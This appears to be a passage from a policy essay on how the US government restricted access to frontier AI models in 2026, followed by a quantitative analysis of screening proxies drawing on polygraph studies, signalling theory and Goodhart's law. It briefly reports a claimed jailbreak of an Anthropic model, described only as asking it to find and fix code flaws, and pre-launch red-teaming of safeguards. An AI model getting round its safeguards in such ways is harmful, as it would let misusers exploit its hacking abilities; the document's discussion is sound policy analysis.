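When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely, and that defenders needed to act first. On this view, restricting access gives defenders time, and its value depends on how quickly they use it. The early results are mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical assessment by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, the firm counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers. Fixes may be under way for some of those. But a defender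 who has not repaired a known flaw is still exposed when an open model finds it six months later.

Developers of open models can limit some abilities themselves. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model scored 33%, so one generation of general progress raised the score far more than removing the material lowered it.

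The limit is looser in biology. Good protein design tools are already open, and Anthropic used some of them when it tested Mythos 5.1's ability to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. But someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which can't be downloaded. A few months' delay also helps biologists less than programmers. Programmers can sometimes fix a flaw in an afternoon, but a new vaccine usually takes far longer than closed models' current lead.

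## How have governments decided who may use the most capable AI models?

In mid-June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, it let selected American organisations use one of them. It later began choosing "trusted partners" for early access to new models, but by October it had not published the criteria a partner must meet.

### From testing models to choosing users

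Before June, the US government tested models but did not choose who used them. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave unreleased models to scientists at a small Commerce Department centre, and in May the centre made similar arrangements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Rozen and Godoy of Reuters.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to work with officials to select those partners. Trump gave agencies until 1 August to design this system. He did not define a trusted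 partner, and he specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different law to order Anthropic to get a licence before it exported Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or gave any foreign national access to either model, even inside the US. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the more restricted sibling of Mythos 5, to the public on 9 June. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

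After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick relaxed the ban on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, which he listed in an annex to his letter (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). The more dangerous model came back first while Fable 5 stayed offline, probably because Anthropic could limit Mythos to a list of customers, whereas Fable was a product for the general public.

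On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the process, cites a report that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

| Measure | Who could use the model | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
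| Directive of 12 June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | On paper, US citizens and permanent residents; in practice, no customers | Export control law |
| Letter of 26 June, Mythos 5 | More than 100 listed US institutions and their foreign employees | An exemption from the same licence rule |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | About 20 customers | A government request; OpenAI cited no legal order |
| Framework completed by 1 August | Trusted partners, before general release | A voluntary scheme under the executive order |

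### The administration's security case

An official told Axios that the department acted because another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

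The warning came from Amazon, among others. Its chief executive passed a researcher's finding about Fable to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. That makes the warning more credible but does not show that the flaw was serious.

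Anthropic said the technique was minor and amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Some of them work for companies that benefit from access to strong models. Still, the technical case for the ban looks weak on the public record, because the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

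Officials could justify a short pause without being sure about the flaw. One export lawyer, in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that it is prudent to stop access first and settle the technical merits later, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. This argument is persuasive for a weekend's pause, but less so for the 18 days that Fable was under export control, when officials could examine the technique themselves.

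Officials and Anthropic also differ on what happened before the ban. The official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its launch. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds when they received Amazon's warning.

### Applying a nationality rule to millions of users

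Anthropic had no quick way to apply Lutnick's rule. Checking passports would not have been enough, because export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. A French engineer could use Fable with a green card but not with a work visa. Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of everyone using a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic also sells access to businesses, which pass it on to their own employees and customers. One such business, Legion LegalTech, had staff in Canada. Anthropic could see the company's account but would not normally know which person was using it. An employer has a far easier task under the ordinary deemed export rules when it checks a single engineer.

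Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, which gave Anthropic good reason to block too many people rather than too few. Reddie suggests the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few customers online, such as defence contractors that already record the status of their staff, but it received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. As a result, a rule against foreigners also excluded every American customer.

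Companies could make such a rule work better with more time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls to establish users' nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic already check identity documents for their cybersecurity schemes, but checking them for every user would be costly and intrusive.

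Even with perfect checks, the rule would have had the usual weaknesses of nationality rules. A military intelligence service can rent an American's account, and an American criminal could also jailbreak Fable.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second power lets the department privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters, usually to stop chip companies selling to particular Chinese buyers.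 It had never sent one covering every foreigner in the world.

Both powers apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. The department's past advice suggests that it does not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

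*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that using Fable does not involve the "release" of technology or source code that a deemed export requires, because the user sees only the model's answers, never its weights. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. But the regulations exempt machine-readable software from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer counts as technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

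Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to rule on that claim.

The list of 26 June had the same uncertain basis because it was an exemption from the licence rule, and it lost its legal function when the controls ended. OpenAI's list was different because the company cited only a government request, which a developer can in principle refuse. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

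### What an approved list leaves out

Anthropic could easily apply Lutnick's list by checking whether a customer's name was on it. The list also made eligibility depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. A foreign engineer at a listed power company could now use Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted one still could not. Lutnick in effect trusted each listed organisation to supervise its own staff, as the AUKUS governments do with their authorised users.

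An organisation that was not on the list had no stated criteria to meet. Anthropic described the chosen organisations as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A regional hospital might fit that description, but it could not learn why officials had picked others first or what it would have to change to be added. One factor became public when Semafor reported that officials had worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. According to the news site The State of AI, Lutnick could also change the list at any time and bring back licensing, so even the chosen organisations could not count on keeping their access.

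It is not clear who chose OpenAI's 20 customers. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while O'Brien reported that the administration had approved them. If OpenAI drew up the list and officials only read it, the criteria were OpenAI's. If officials could remove names, they had a veto but no published rule for using it. OpenAI had not named the customers when O'Brien wrote, so outsiders could not infer a rule from the choices.

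### The trusted partner programme

In July, officials seemed to be making such approvals permanent. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter. One said the White House would decide which companies could use new models through "Gold Eagle", a programme it had launched that week to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need government approval for each participant. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope" were entirely up to the companies.

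These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the official was describing the companies' legal position, while the sources may have been describing what companies expected to happen if they ignored the government's wishes. The administration had blocked one developer's models only a month earlier. But the claim about Gold Eagle rests on anonymous sources and goes beyond what Trump ordered. He asked for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A separate part of the order made choosing trusted partners a joint task with developers.

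The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and discussed it three days later with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the tests cover hacking ability. They reportedly apply only to closed models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*), so an organisation that officials do not choose can still download a strong open model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, and CNBC judged that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

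In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion over membership of the trusted partner programme, which it described as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. That month, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they argued secrecy favours the largest AI companies, because officials had shown the framework to a selected group that excluded most smaller and open-source developers. Would-be partners face a similar problem, because a company whose competitor has already been admitted may be able to learn informally what officials want.

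The order provides no appeal. Trump included a standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so a rejected organisation could not sue under the order alone. It might have grounds under another law, but it would first have to find out whether officials had rejected it or a developer had never nominated it.

The programme's status in December 2026 is unclear. Federal policy moved towards what Trump called "self-policing" on 29 September, when six companies signed a one-page accord on audits and internal controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports deadlines concerning auditors, board reviews and the monitoring of models, but does not mention trusted partners. Ordinary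 customers do not need partner status to use the latest general models, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone in November. The government still helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, the company's top cybersecurity tier, but neither has said publicly whether that review uses the trusted partner criteria.

### What should replace private approval?

OpenAI complied in June but objected to the practice. It wrote that government approval should not become "the long-term default", because the practice keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI also loses sales when it cannot release a model widely, but that does not refute its point about defenders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat working on AI legislation, objected that officials were choosing company by company with no law, process or oversight.

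Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, also wants a predictable process set out in law. He argues in TAG24's *Trump administration to review "closed" AI models before release* that a voluntary review covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that major developers could decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. A law could address both concerns, but Congress would have to decide which models it covers. The administration has so far made that decision in secret.

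The most specific proposal on eligibility is in Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. At present, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for frontier models and decides which models cross it, so Liu also wants the tests assessed by outside research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

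If eligibility depended on an organisation's function, applicants could use public records to prove that they run a water system or a bank. This would show that an organisation needs the model but not that its staff are trustworthy, so officials would still need another check for misuse. Some companies would also stretch the definition of critical infrastructure, much as Soviet institutes had reason to describe more of their scientists as senior. The government could reasonably keep its findings about individual applicants secret. Keeping the criteria secret is harder to justify, since Britain publishes guidance on how companies join the AUKUS list even though the list covers sensitive defence technology.

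Outsiders have also lost one way to judge whether restrictions are necessary. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this reporting arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings.

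### Access for allied governments

Lutnick's June directive did not distinguish allies from adversaries, so the same rule applied to a British civil servant and a Russian intelligence officer. Older schemes, such as AUKUS and Britain's academic checks, do make that distinction. Trump's executive order does not mention allied governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch. Read literally, the directive then barred the institute from using the model it had helped to make safer. The directive did not affect Anthropic's older models, so the company's foreign partners in Project Glasswing presumably kept access to Mythos Preview.

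The first exemptions were for American institutions. According to Semafor, European officials and other allies complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington, and they did not know when their own access would return. Fable became available again worldwide at the start of July. Mythos has been slower to reach allies in at least the life sciences, where Anthropic's programme was still open only to certain US organisations in September.

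The British institute has since had deep access to both companies' strongest models, but as an evaluator, so its access doesn't help a British hospital that wants to defend its network. Public accounts of the June dispute don't mention a similar role for an EU body, though one may exist.

Allies also have to consider whether Washington might cut them off again. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the ban damaged the administration's aim of selling American AI abroad, when other countries increasingly want to control the AI they depend on. If an allied government responds by running an open model on its own computers, American officials will have no say over who uses it.

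## How far wrong can a proxy go when nobody can check it?

An unchecked proxy can turn away more than a hundred harmless people for each misuser it stops. If enough misusers learn to fake the credential, the proxy does worse than refusing applicants at random. The size of the error depends on a few rates that programmes seldom know, especially the share of applicants who are misusers and the share of misusers who can fake the credential.

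### Ten misusers among 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an access programme and 10 of them would misuse what it gives them. The programme requires a credential, such as five years' work at a recognised institution. We assume this requirement turns away 80% of the misusers and 10% of everyone else. The programme then refuses 1,007 people, of whom 8 are misusers and 999 are harmless. It admits the other 8,993, including 2 misusers.

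Screening with the proxy lowers the chance that an admitted person is a misuser from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500. But only 1 in 126 of the people refused under the proxy is a misuser, so anyone who inferred bad intent from a refusal would nearly always be wrong.

Now suppose that half of the ten misusers can fake the credential. Those five get in, and the requirement stops four of the other five, so six misusers get in instead of two. The programme still refuses 999 harmless people, because they aren't faking anything, but it stops only half as many misusers as before.

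To try other numbers, let N be the number of applicants and b the base rate of misusers. Let s be the share of misusers who fail the proxy when they can't fake it, f the share of harmless people who fail it, and g the share of misusers who can fake it. Then:

misusers refused = N × b × s × (1 − g)

misusers admitted = N × b × [1 − s × (1 − g)]

false exclusions = N × (1 − b) × f

false exclusions per misuser refused = (1 − b) × f ÷ [b × s × (1 − g)]

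The last figure is about 125 if nobody can fake the credential and 250 if half the misusers can. When s × (1 − g) drops below f, the proxy refuses a smaller share of misusers than of honest people. At these rates, that happens when more than seven-eighths of misusers can fake the credential, and refusing one applicant in ten at random would then keep out more misusers than the proxy does.

A programme will find g especially hard to estimate, since successful fakers leave no record of the deception. Covert tests provide some evidence. GAO set up three fictitious companies to test US licensing of radioactive materials, and the checks stopped two of them. Three attempts are far too few to estimate a rate, and GAO's investigators may have been better at deception than most criminals and worse than a foreign intelligence service. But since one company passed, it is hard to defend assuming that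 g is zero.

### The polygraph table

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a well-known calculation of this kind. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and the US Energy Department was using it to look for spies among its laboratory staff. The council's committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It expected real screening to be less accurate. The committee then calculated the results for two thresholds, one that catches most spies and one that clears most loyal employees.

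| Screen | Harmless people who fail | Misusers or spies who fail | Misusers or spies who pass | Chance that someone who passes is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Assumed credential | 999 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Assumed credential, half of misusers fake it | 999 | 4 | 6 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Polygraph, suspicious threshold | 1,598 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Polygraph, lenient threshold | 39 | 2 | 8 | 1 in 1,245 |

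The assumed credential catches as many people as the polygraph does on its suspicious setting, with about 600 fewer false alarms. Under the committee's statistical model, it would have an accuracy index of about 0.93. The example is therefore generous to credentials, which nobody designed to detect intent.

Both polygraph settings caused problems. According to the National Research Council, the CIA at one point had several hundred officers with unresolved results and had in effect suspended some of them for years, which devastated morale. Other agencies seemed to prefer the lenient setting. The Defense Department reported significant responses or admissions in only 290 of 8,784 examinations. The lenient setting avoids most false accusations, but a pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245. The committee nevertheless found a widespread belief among officials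 that a person who passes is "cleared". It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three such tests before he had done considerable damage.

Later research has given little reason to revise the calculation. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, a 2019 review of such research on a common polygraph method, concluded that the studies' quality had changed little and that the council's main conclusions still stood.

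The base rate matters far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. When the committee applied the same hypothetical polygraph to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98% of those who failed were guilty, compared with between 0.5 and 5% among the 10,000 employees. The same is true of the assumed credential. If the programme cut its error rate for harmless people from 10% to 5%, it would make 62 false exclusions per misuser stopped instead of 125. If the error rate stayed at 10% but only one of the 10,000 applicants were a misuser, it would make 1,250. The committee mentioned one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and at that base rate the programme would make 12,500.

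Redirection programmes have an easier task. Suppose half of a programme's 10,000 applicants are real weapons experts, and its criterion admits 80% of the experts and 10% of the others. The programme takes in 4,000 experts and 500 others, so 89% of its participants are experts. A criterion that is quite good at finding weapons scientists in a weapons institute can still be hopeless at finding the one dangerous person in a university.

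### When the declarations themselves are unreliable

The redirection example assumes known error rates. Nobody knew them for IPP, so the Energy Department and GAO could disagree about the programme's participants and neither could settle the matter.

Let p be the true share of participants with weapons experience and c the share who declare it. A fraction u of the real experts stay silent, perhaps because their government told them to. A fraction v of the others claim experience they don't have. The people who declare experience are then the experts who speak up plus the non-experts who make it up:

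c = p × (1 − u) + (1 − p) × v

Solving for the true share gives

p = (c − v) ÷ (1 − u − v)

In GAO's sample of IPP projects, the declared share of experts, c, was 46%. If a fifth of the experts didn't declare their expertise and nobody lied, the true share was 58%. If every expert declared it and a tenth of the others lied, the true share was 40%. In a sample of 6,453 people, these two estimates differ by about 1,100 experts. If both errors occurred, the true share was 51%, close to the declared share because they largely cancelled out.

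Even if GAO had obtained forms from every participant in the programme, it would have known c precisely but nothing about u or v. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, but they can measure the test's error rates on patients whose condition they know from another source. GAO could not do the same because it had no group of scientists whose pasts it knew.

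It did have their dates of birth, which help a little. At least 15% of the sample were too young to have Soviet-era experience, so the true share can't have been above 85%. If nobody falsely claimed that experience, no more than about 46% of the experts can have stayed silent. This still leaves a wide range. The sample as a whole would have reached the department's 60% minimum if 23% of the experts had stayed silent, which is plausible for people who had spent their careers under secrecy rules.

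Undeclared weapons experience also distorts comparisons between institutes. Suppose 60% of the staff at each of two institutes have such experience. At the first, all of them declare it. At the second, which did more secret work, only half of them do, so just 30% of the staff declare experience. An official who ranked the institutes by their declarations would fund the first, although the second may well be more worrying.

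### Who can afford the credential?

So far the error rates have been fixed numbers, but in practice people choose whether to acquire a credential. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out what an employer can learn from that choice. His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

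A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than taking the lower wage, so they don't study. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the lower wage, so they do. The employer can then sort the workers perfectly, even if studying teaches them nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect, but only because studying is harder for less productive workers.

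The offensive security certificates that Anthropic accepts don't meet this condition, because the exam is no harder for a skilled criminal than for a skilled defender. Spence noted in passing that the difficulty of acquiring a signal can depend on one ability and not another. Here it depends on capability, but the programme also needs evidence about willingness to cause harm.

Making the exam harder doesn't solve this. Suppose that the criminal and the defender each spend half a unit of effort per unit of difficulty, and that access is worth 1 unit of effort to each of them. Both will take any exam with a difficulty below 2, and neither will take one above it. But if access is worth 2 units to the criminal, an exam with a difficulty of 3, which takes 1.5 units of effort, will deter only the defender.

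An identity check does better on this test, although a passport contains no information about anyone's intentions. An honest applicant loses little by becoming traceable, while a criminal risks prison. The difference disappears if the criminal uses a stolen identity or lives in a country that won't prosecute.

Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from "indices", such as age, which they can't. Nationality is close to an index, since few people can change it quickly. This makes it harder to game than a criterion applicants can meet by studying.

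Spence's model also assumes feedback that an access programme may not get. In his job market, employers find out after hiring how productive each worker is, and sooner or later drop mistaken beliefs about what education shows. An access programme may not see any misuse for years, and it never learns what the people it refused would have done. A committee could believe for decades that long service indicates trustworthiness without seeing any evidence for or against it.

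### What can an interested government credibly say?

Certification shifts the need for trust from the applicant to whoever vouches for them. At the science centres, the scientist's own government did the vouching, and its institutes gained from every approved project, so its certification may not have been reliable.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed advice from someone who knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different outcome. When their model is applied to the science centres, each scientist has a level of danger between 0 and 1, with every level equally common. The funder wants to match its support to the true level. The government knows the level, can say anything without penalty, and wants the funder to act as if every scientist were 0.1 more dangerous than they are.

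If the funder believed exact figures, the government would add 0.1 to each. The funder would expect this and subtract it, so the government would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless. A rough label can still be informative. With a bias of 0.1, the two sides can manage at most two categories, "low" for scientists below 0.3 and "high" for everyone above. The funder treats a "low" scientist as a 0.15 and a "high" one as a 0.65, the middle of each range. For a scientist at exactly 0.3, the government would like the funder to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the labels. It prefers "low" for scientists below 0.3 and "high" for those above, so it has no reason to mislabel anyone.

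A larger bias leaves room for fewer categories. If x is the bias, k categories are possible only if

2 × x × k × (k − 1) < 1

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives an equivalent formula for the largest possible number of categories. A bias of 0.01 allows seven categories, and a bias of 0.05 allows three. If the bias is more than a quarter of the scale, the advice carries no information, a threshold that *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) also calculates.

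The categories also get wider in the direction of the bias. In the example, "high" covers 70% of the scale, much like the label "senior weapons scientist", which fitted tens of thousands of people. The resemblance proves little, because nobody has measured the Russian government's bias and officials may have wanted a broad label for convenience. But it suggests that asking for a finer grading would not have produced better information, because a government that couldn't credibly separate the top tenth from the rest would have put more people in the top tenth.

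The real situation differed from the model in at least two ways. The funder in the model discounts certificates, but the State Department largely took them at face value, so real exaggeration could have done more damage. Russia also had a financial reason to make ordinary scientists sound dangerous and a security reason to hide its most dangerous ones, so the certificates may have been most misleading about the scientists who mattered most.

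Sobel and Crawford also found that, before it learns the facts, an adviser can expect to do better when its advice can be more precise. A certifying government therefore has some reason to accept outside checks, because they would make its word more credible. Russia refused to supply even résumés, so it presumably valued secrecy more than that credibility. The governments' interests are closer in the AUKUS scheme, so Britain's certificates can reasonably be more detailed.

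### A criterion that pays

Once money depends on a criterion, people have a reason to meet it in whatever way is easiest. This is the popular version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

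Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a proxy can go wrong, and the first involves no cheating. Any imperfect measure is partly noise, so choosing the highest scorers selects partly for luck. Suppose half the variation in scientists' seniority on paper reflects expertise, and the rest comes from office politics and generous job titles. In the simplest statistical model, scientists who rank well above their colleagues on paper will, on average, be only half as far above them in expertise. The State Department would have had this problem when it ranked proposals by seniority, even if every institute had been honest.

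Cheating becomes a problem when the people being measured know the rule. IPP's 60% minimum put little pressure on institutes in practice, but suppose the department had enforced it strictly while still relying on declarations. In the version of the sample where 40% of participants were real experts and a tenth of the others falsely claimed to be, the declared share was 46%. If enforcement had raised that tenth to 35%, the declared share would have risen to 61%. The programme would have met the 60% minimum without gaining any weapons scientists, and an auditor counting declarations would have recorded a success.

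People can also respond by producing more of what the programme pays for. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A programme that pays for weapons expertise gives an institute a reason to keep its weapons teams and even train new members. IPP's crude 1991 cut-off gave some protection against this, because nobody in 2005 could acquire experience from before 1991. It made experience something like one of Spence's indices, since an institute could lie about it but couldn't create more of it. The science centres' seniority rule had no cut-off date, so anyone who stayed long enough could become senior.

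Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ both in the trait that interests an observer and in how easily they can game the measure of it. In their model, as the stakes rise, the observer learns more about the ability to game and less about the trait. The evidence from real tests is more encouraging. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a school accountability exercise or for admission to top universities. When more was at stake, scores better predicted how students did at university, even though the gap between richer and poorer students widened, which fits the idea that richer families paid for preparation.

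One plausible reason is that the habits and resources that help a student prepare for an exam also help at university. If so, the ability to game the exam was part of what universities wanted. Access programmes seem to have no equivalent, because a talent for assembling convincing paperwork is no sign of honesty and might be a slight sign of dishonesty.

### When is a weak proxy still worth using?

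A programme can be right to use a bad proxy if misuse would do enormous harm and a refusal costs little. Let H be the average harm done by a misuser who gets in, and R the cost of refusing a harmless person, including what the public loses by it. If the check itself costs next to nothing, the proxy is worth having when

b × s × (1 − g) × H > (1 − b) × f × R

or, put differently, when H is more than R multiplied by the number of false exclusions per misuser refused. With the assumed credential that number was 125, or 250 when half the misusers could fake it. If a false exclusion costs $10,000, the credential pays for itself once the average misuser would do more than $1.25 million of harm, or $2.5 million with the faking. Spending $100 on checking each of the 10,000 applicants would raise these figures only to about $1.4 million and $2.7 million.

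Harm from pathogens can easily reach this threshold. A misuser with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage does $10 million of harm on average, four times the threshold for the half-faked credential. Misuse of the most powerful hacking tools can also reach it easily, but misuse of a discounted subscription to an ordinary model might never do so.

R varies just as much. The National Research Council observed that turning away a nuclear physicist harms both the government and the applicant more than turning away a would-be baggage screener, because the screener can more easily find another job and the employer can more easily find another applicant. It concluded that suspicious thresholds make most sense when false alarms do little harm and a missed spy could do great damage. In cybersecurity, a false exclusion may cause a large loss. If refusing someone who would have protected a hospital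 causes an average loss of $100,000, the break-even harm with faking rises to $25 million.

A second check can bring R down again. If a fuller review cleared 900 of the 999 harmless people and none of the misusers, the programme would make about 25 false exclusions per misuser instead of 250. Doctors often follow a cheap test with an accurate one in this way. The council pointed out that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph.

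The condition also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. Someone an AI company turns away may find an open-weight model that is nearly as good a few months later. If refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm, the break-even figure is ten times higher.

A weak proxy can even increase the danger if people trust it too much. In the faking example, six misusers get in instead of ten. But suppose the credential reassures staff so much that they watch one another less closely, and each misuser who gets in can do two-thirds more harm. The programme has then refused 999 harmless people without reducing the total harm. The council likewise worried that passing polygraph results would lead agencies to relax other precautions.

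An imperfect proxy can also improve security. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) found that giving low-risk passengers lighter airport screening could improve security overall even if some attackers got into the schemes, as long as enough passengers joined and the effort saved went into screening everyone else. Similarly, a vetting office with 10,000 applicants and an average of one hour for each could spend half an hour on each of the 8,000 with good credentials and three hours on each of the other 2,000. Whether that helps depends on what the staff do with the three hours. An airport officer can search a bag more thoroughly, but a vetting officer who has only a CV to look at will learn little more by spending longer on it.

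Deterrence is the hardest benefit to measure. If the credential discourages half the misusers from applying and nobody can fake it, the programme refuses four misusers and admits one instead of two. Its record looks worse, however, because false exclusions per misuser stopped rise from 125 to 250. The National Research Council thought polygraph testing probably did deter some people, but was struck by how little research there was on the question.

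The committee also advised against deciding on polygraph screening by a numerical comparison of costs and benefits. Many of the inputs were guesses, and it saw no scientific way to weigh laboratory morale against the chance of catching a spy. That is a good reason not to treat $2.5 million as a finding, but the calculation can still show which guess the decision depends on. If a programme would pass the test at any believable level of harm, its managers needn't agree on the exact level. If it passes only when almost nobody can fake the credential, they know to investigate first how easily it can be faked.

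The same calculation has lower stakes for redirection programmes, since a false inclusion only wastes a grant. The 97 IPP projects in GAO's sample paid their participants $25.1 million. If 58% of those people were real weapons experts, the programme paid about $6,700 for each expert it reached. If only 40% were, it paid about $9,700. The difference mattered to taxpayers, but anyone willing to pay $6,700 to keep a bomb designer from going to North Korea would probably have paid $9,700 too. The more doubtful assumption was that the money made the designer any less likely to go.

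## What can a programme check when it cannot check the person?

A programme that cannot judge a person can check the person's work, a sample of the claims about them, their conduct after admission, or whether the people vouching for them would face consequences if they were wrong. Checks on work and on sampled claims suit redirection programmes best, while checks on conduct suit access programmes.

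### Checking the work

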